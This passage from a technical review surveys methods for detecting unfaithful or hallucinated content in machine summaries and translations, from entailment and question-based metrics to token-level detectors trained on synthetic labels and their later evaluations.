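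FactCC had a correlation of 0.36 with human scores but 0.59 with density, and DAE had correlations of 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human scores about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC. The team then tested how often each measure correctly identified the more faithful of two systems.

| Measure | All pairs of systems (%) | Faithful systems that copy little (%) |
|---|---|---|
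| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| Adversarially trained metric | 85.3 | 59.2 |

All three existing measures did worse than chance on the faithful systems that copied little, which were the best abstractive systems of the time. The last row shows the team's remedy, a classifier trained with a penalty on any internal representation from which density could be predicted. It scored 59.2%, which is better than chance but still a poor basis for choosing between two good systems.

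Durmus and colleagues did not include FEQA or any other question-based metric in this test. FEQA also rewards copying, so it might well have done badly in a similar test. The results also make the entailment metrics' wins described above less conclusive. FactCC and DAE had beaten FEQA on FRANK, where the partial correlations removed differences in copying between systems but not between summaries from the same system.

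### From questions to claims

Most recent detectors don't use questions. They decide whether a source document supports a claim, usually a sentence of the output. Like FEQA, they compare the text with the source instead of a reference summary, and they check it in small pieces. They are not direct successors to FEQA, however, since entailment methods like SummaC also had both features. A few metrics still generate questions, including *LongSumEval* (2026).

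*FaithLens*, by Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), is a small model, with 8 billion parameters, trained to detect hallucinations and explain its verdicts. To build its training data, the team had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write explanations for public training examples, then kept the examples with correct labels and useful explanations. A further round of training rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led an untuned model to the correct verdict.

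The other kind, often called a language-model judge, is a general-purpose model prompted to check whether the source supports the claim. Si and colleagues compared both kinds on 12 tasks, including summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, and claims that require combining several facts. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Detector | Type | Average macro-F1 (%) |
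|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Trained detector | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Language-model judge | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning mode) | Language-model judge | 84.4 |
| MiniCheck | Trained detector | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | Language-model judge | 76.1 |

The gap between the first two is too small to mean much, but checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. XSum summaries, the hardest material in 2020, were still the hardest of the 12 tasks for both, at 79.0% for FaithLens and 72.7% for GPT-5.2. Si and colleagues also tried splitting each claim into single facts before checking it. FaithLens gained 0.2 points and GPT-5.2 lost 0.2, so strong models apparently gain little from the fine subdivision that FEQA depended on.

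In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) checked whether metrics' scores rose after people corrected errors in summaries by hand. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve. Several trained metrics' scores did, but harmless rewording or an added sentence from the source could change them just as much. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini was the most dependable, as its scores rose after real corrections and were mostly unaffected by the other edits.

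That judge sometimes confused faithfulness with factuality. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include false statements, with one summary that matched the altered article and another that was true but unsupported by it. The judge preferred the unsupported summary in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The rate is low, but it could matter for sources that are fictional, outdated or wrong.

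Diab's recent work on summarization also uses a language-model judge. In *DWTSumm*, Salama, Youssef and Diab (2026) condense long medical and legal documents with a wavelet transform, a signal-processing technique that separates a broad pattern from local detail. They apply it to the sequence of sentence embeddings, then retrieve the sentences closest to the result. These sentences can serve as the summary or guide GPT-4o in writing one. To measure factual consistency, they used G-Eval, in which a language model grades each summary from 1 to 5. A second measure, "fidelity", is the similarity between the embeddings of the whole document and the summary.

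| Documents | Method | Factual consistency (1–5) | Fidelity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o alone | 4.0 | 91.6 |
| Medical | Wavelet method alone | 5.0 | 94.4 |
| Medical | Wavelet method with GPT-4o | 5.0 | 95.1 |
| Legal | GPT-4o alone | 4.4 | 92.8 |
| Legal | Wavelet method alone | 5.0 | 97.1 |
| Legal | Wavelet method with GPT-4o | 5.0 | 98.1 |

Salama and colleagues read these results as evidence of fewer hallucinations, but they report no human evaluation. An average of 5.0 out of 5 would mean that the judge found essentially nothing wrong with any summary, so either the summaries were very good or the judge was lenient. Fidelity mostly reflects shared subject matter, so a summary that gave the wrong drug dose or named the losing party as the winner could still score above 90%. The wavelet method also builds on the document's own sentences, so some of its advantage may come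 from copying, a shortcut that Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto had warned about.

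## Detecting hallucinations word by word

A FEQA score applies to a whole sentence, and Kamoi and colleagues found that even question-based metrics stronger than FEQA were poor at locating errors. Zhou and colleagues, including Diab, made locating errors their task. Their detector takes a source text and a machine-written output and labels every output token 0 if the source supports it or 1 if it is hallucinated. The detector needs no human-written reference, so it can check a system's output while the system is in use. It does not look for omissions.

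### The test set

To test the detector on translation, the team took 250 Chinese sentences, 150 from patents and 100 from texts about COVID-19, and translated each into English with two systems. These were a standard Transformer and MBART, which starts from a model already trained on text in many languages. The training data for both had almost 4.8 million sentence pairs from law, news and subtitles but only 870 from patents. The team chose unfamiliar material because translation systems are especially prone to hallucinate on it.

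Three bilingual annotators saw the source, a reference translation and the system's output. They marked the smallest set of words whose removal or replacement would make the output faithful. If the correct translation is "John likes Mary, but Mary does not like John" and the system produces "John likes Mary, and Mary likes John", only "and" and the second "likes" count as hallucinated. The majority decided each token's label.

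Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was about 0.56 for tokens and 0.67 for whole sentences. The token figure is moderate, and well below the roughly 0.8 for Maynez and colleagues' annotations of XSum summaries, which Zhou and colleagues reused as their summarization test set. Zhou and colleagues suspected that their own annotators had trouble telling hallucinations from ungrammatical wording and sometimes couldn't follow the patents.

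### Training on altered sentences

Labeled training data did not exist, so the team generated it automatically. They started from a correct translation or a reference summary, masked a random share of its words (up to 60% for translation and 40% for summaries) and replaced some others with random words. BART then rebuilt the sentence without access to the source, so it filled the gaps with plausible made-up words.

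A program then compared the new sentence with the original by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Every word of the new sentence that had to be deleted or substituted was labeled 1, and the rest 0. Suppose, to take an invented example, that the original is "The engineer repaired the old bridge in March" and BART produces "The engineer fixed the bridge in early June":

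| New sentence | The | engineer | fixed | the | bridge | in | early | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The | engineer | repaired | the | bridge | in | – | March |
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Early" and "June" are real hallucinations. "Fixed" is a harmless synonym, but it is also labeled 1 because edit distance compares words, not meanings. The missing "old" does not affect the labels. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that some labels would be wrong but found the labels good enough for training.

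The labels can also miss hallucinations, because any word kept from the original gets a 0 whether or not the source supports it. In XSum, most reference summaries contain details missing from the article, so the detector learns to accept some unsupported words.

The detector is a pretrained language model, XLM-R for translation and RoBERTa for summaries, fine-tuned on these labels. During training it received the source, the correct sentence and the altered sentence. To stop it from simply comparing the two sentences, the team randomly dropped 30% of the correct sentence's tokens for translation and 50% for summaries. At test time the detector worked without a correct sentence.

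For translation, the team also tried altering a machine-made paraphrase of the correct sentence instead of the sentence itself, which raised F1 on the Transformer's output from 63.7 to 65.8. On summaries, the same change lowered F1 from 61.7 to 43.6 or less, depending on which summarizer wrote the paraphrases. One likely reason is that summarizers themselves often hallucinate.

The training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize, has two parts:

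L = L_pred + αL_mlm

L_pred penalizes predicting the wrong labels. L_mlm penalizes failing to restore masked words in the source and the correct sentence, a task that helps the model represent its input. The weight α was 0.6 for translation and 0.5 for summaries.

### How often the labels were right

Zhou and colleagues compared the detector with three simple methods. Alignment flags output words that a program can't pair with any source word. Word matching flags words that don't occur in the source, using an automatically built dictionary for Chinese. Synonym matching also accepts listed synonyms. The table gives F1 for hallucinated words as a percentage. The last column shows what a rule that flags every word would score. This score is not from the paper and was calculated from the share of hallucinated words.

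| Output | Hallucinated words (%) | Alignment | Word matching | Synonym matching | Detector | Flag every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Transformer | 18.1 | 29.5 | 9.1 | – | 65.8 | 30.7 |
| Translation, MBART | 11.1 | 9.9 | 3.2 | – | 41.9 | 20.0 |
| Summaries, pointer-generator | 46.1 | 38.9 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 63.1 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 52.9 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 63.7 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
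| Summaries, Transformer | 46.7 | 34.5 | 53.8 | 58.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| Summaries, BERTS2S | 37.5 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 55.5 | 54.6 |

The detector was far better than the alternatives on translation, but about a third of its flags on the Transformer's output were wrong, and it missed about a third of the hallucinated words.

The detector's results on summaries are much weaker than they look. Synonym matching came within about four points of the detector on every system. A rule that flags every word has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the hallucinated share p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). With around half the words hallucinated, this useless rule scores higher than the detector on two of the four systems and within a point of it on the others. The detector's labels still carry some information. In the pointer-generator's summaries, 57% of the words it flagged were hallucinated, compared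 with about 31% of the words it accepted. Zhou and colleagues suspected that input length was part of the problem, since RoBERTa reads at most 512 tokens and they had to cut an average of 158 from each article.

They also reported a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and true percentages of hallucinated words, but it is based on only six points, one for each row of the table. The two translation systems have low percentages and the four summarizers have high ones, so a detector that merely flagged more words in summaries would also get a high correlation. A detector can also get the percentage right while flagging the wrong words. Their detector flagged 18.6% of the words in the Transformer's translations, close to the true 18.1%, but a third of those flags were wrong. The correlation suggests that the detector can compare the average output of different systems, but it gives little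 evidence about whether any single flag is correct.

### Ignoring suspect words in training

A detector with this many errors can still be useful for cleaning training data, where a wrong flag wastes only one word. Zhou and colleagues tried this with self-training, in which one system translates new sentences, in this case 2.9 million from Chinese patents, and a second system learns from the translations. Many of the first system's translations were only partly wrong. One had "capital" instead of "resistor" but was otherwise usable.

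Earlier filtering methods discarded whole sentences. Zhou and colleagues instead removed the flagged words from the training loss, a method they call token loss truncation. If p_t is the probability that the second system gives to word t, and h_t is 1 for a flagged word and 0 otherwise, the loss for a sentence becomes:

L = −Σ (1 − h_t) log p_t

The second system still receives "capital" as context but gets no reward for producing it. The team measured translation quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference.

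| Training method | BLEU | Words flagged by the detector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain self-training | 19.3 | 10.0 |
| Self-training with random noise in the input | 20.0 | 12.6 |
| Plain self-training, discarding whole suspect sentences | 19.9 | 8.3 |
| Plain self-training, ignoring flagged words | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| Self-training with noise, ignoring flagged words | 21.0 | 7.3 |

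The best variant scored 1.7 points above plain self-training, but it also added noise to the input. Ignoring flagged words raised the score by about one point, with or without the noise.

The fall in hallucinations is weaker evidence, because the team used its own detector both to choose the words to ignore and to count the hallucinations afterward. A system trained without the flagged words should produce fewer words of that kind, whether or not the flags were right. BLEU doesn't have this problem because it compares the system's output with human translations.

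The second use was on noisy text from the web. A 2019 competition had asked teams to select the best sentence pairs from large Nepali–English and Sinhala–English collections. Zhou and colleagues trained on the winning team's selection, ignoring the flagged words. They reached BLEU scores of 7.4 for Nepali and 8.1 for Sinhala, the best results on that test, though still very low. On a larger and noisier Sinhala selection of 10 million English words, the score was 5.18 with the method and 0.14 without it. For Nepali, using more than 2 million words made results much worse with or without the method, perhaps because many of the pairs were misaligned or in the wrong language.

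The team also tried the method on quality estimation, the older task of marking each word of a translation as good or bad. The standard score multiplies the F1 for good words by the F1 for bad ones. On an English–German test from a 2018 competition, the model scored 46.7 after training on human-labeled data, ahead of the previous best of 44.8. Because that version used no synthetic data, this result supports the choice of model more than the method of making labels. When trained only on synthetic labels, the model scored 34.3, between the competition's first place (44.0) and third (30.0).

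### Tests by other groups

The original translation test used unfamiliar material, where hallucinations are common. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, searched for rare ones in ordinary translations. They trained a German–English system, used it to translate about 1.3 million clean sentences of the same kind as its training data, and ran several detection methods on the output. One was Zhou and colleagues' detector, which they rebuilt with the published code and which scored each translation by its share of flagged words. Professional translators then judged 3,415 translations, most of them chosen because at least one method had marked them as suspicious. They judged 2,048 to be correct, 1,073 to have less serious errors and 294 to be hallucinations.

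The word-level detector was among the worst methods for finding the hallucinations, and the vast majority of the translations it flagged were correct. The best method that needed no reference was simply the translation system's own confidence, the average log-probability it gave to the L words it wrote:

(1/L) × Σ log P(word k | source, earlier words)

Guerreiro and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as repetitive loops or output largely detached from the source. In one case, a German sentence about mobile phones became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." The detector was trained on small changes to good sentences, and its training data probably included nothing like that. Guerreiro and colleagues count a wrong name as an ordinary error, though Zhou and colleagues would call it a hallucination. For those errors, Zhou and colleagues' detector was the best of the heuristics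 tested. But the difference in definition doesn't explain the false alarms, since translations with wrong names were not judged correct. Guerreiro and colleagues had expected the detector to flag synonyms and paraphrases, which fits how its training labels were made.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested a related classifier, not the 2021 detector itself. They fine-tuned XLM-R on synthetic errors, an approach partly inspired by Zhou and colleagues, but their classifier judges whole translations and looks for large passages detached from the source. Many of its training examples pair a source with an unrelated translation. Replacing a single phrase, the kind of error the 2021 detector was trained to find, counts as "not hallucinated".

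| Method | F1, English–Chinese | F1, German–English |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R classifier | 88.6 | 33.8 |
| Source-contribution classifier | 86.4 | 81.2 |
| Translation system's confidence | 51.1 | 6.2 |
| Random guessing | 35.5 | 46.8 |

The XLM-R classifier did very well on translated TED talks but found only 21% of the hallucinations in translated European Union legislation. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the legislation being less similar to the training data. Their own source-contribution classifier was more robust, though it has fewer than 400 parameters and XLM-R has 125 million. It measures how much each source word contributes to each output word. When the translation system hallucinates, this pattern hardly changes from one output word to the next.

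Confidence was the best reference-free method in the first study but did worse than guessing on German–English in the second. Xu and colleagues noticed that faithful translations with rare words can get low probabilities, while hallucinations made of common words can get high probabilities. Legal text is full of unfamiliar terms, so confidence may be a good signal only when the material resembles the training data.

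### Word-level detection since then

The 2021 paper directly influenced research into low-resource translation. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, credit Zhou and colleagues with pioneering synthetic hallucination data and use the same general approach for Sinhala–English translation. They alter correct English sentences in five ways, such as swapping names, changing numbers or replacing a word with its opposite, and train a model on the resulting word labels. They also try to fix the labeling problem. In sentences rewritten by a translation model, a word keeps the label 0 if its spelling is close enough to a word in the matching part of the original. "Color" is therefore no longer labeled a hallucination when the original has "colour", but "stated" still is when the original has "said".

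Obeysekara and Jayatilleke's detector has an F1 of 84.1, which can't be compared with the 65.8 above because they measured it on additional synthetic errors, not on human-labeled translations. They also checked whether the detector used the Sinhala source. A version trained on the English alone still reached 62.2, so the artificial errors are partly recognizable without the Sinhala. But when they removed the source from the full detector's input, it could tell altered sentences from correct ones no better than chance.

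*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews detection methods and groups the 2021 paper with HaDes, a 2022 dataset also made by masking words and letting a language model refill them. Human annotators decided which of the new words in HaDes were hallucinations, and 45.5% of the final examples were not. This isn't a general error rate, because the selection favored difficult cases, but it shows why treating every changed word as a hallucination is risky.

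Span-level detection, which marks continuous stretches of text, reached a much larger group of researchers with Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval-2025 evaluation campaign. Teams had to mark the hallucinated spans in text from large language models in 14 languages (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025, *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*). The texts were answers to questions, not translations or summaries, so teams often had to look up the facts, which makes the task closer to checking factuality than faithfulness.

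One entry, *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), closely resembles the 2021 method. The organizers supplied no labeled training data, so the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro write correct answers and then insert hallucinations into them. This produced about 48,000 examples for training a token-level classifier. The idea may not have come from Zhou and colleagues, since making synthetic data with language models was common by then.

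Other teams relied on prompting. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one language model propose spans and three others vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. Exact boundaries remained hard to find, and Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, ranked highly with an average overlap of 0.53. Overlap is the amount of text marked by both system and annotators divided by the amount marked by either.

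Part of the difficulty may be that hallucinations are harder to detect after their first token. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied answers from four open language models in which people had marked the hallucinated spans. They measured how well the model's uncertainty at each token separated hallucinated tokens from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Uncertainty scored close to 0.8 on the first token of a hallucinated span but barely above 0.5 on later ones. Once a model has written a wrong first name, for instance, the surname that follows may be easy to predict. *CORTEX* (2026), a detector for answers based on retrieved documents, scores tokens using a model's internal representations and then smooths the scores across neighboring tokens, which could help it detect the later parts of a span.

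Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply token labels to mathematical reasoning, where a hallucination is a logical slip or a wrong intermediate result and there may be no source text. They collected real solutions from GPT-4o-mini and had four language models mark the mistakes. They avoided synthetic errors because these cover too few patterns and may not reflect how models fail, much the same objection that Guerreiro and colleagues had raised. A detector with 8 billion parameters, trained on the marked solutions, had an F1 of 64 to 69 on flawed solutions from four mathematics benchmarks. The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so the score measures agreement with stronger models, although human raters gave the mathematics labels 4.63 out of 5 for quality. On two programming benchmarks, the same detector's F1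 was only 49 and 41, but adding programming examples to its training data raised the scores to 74 and 70.
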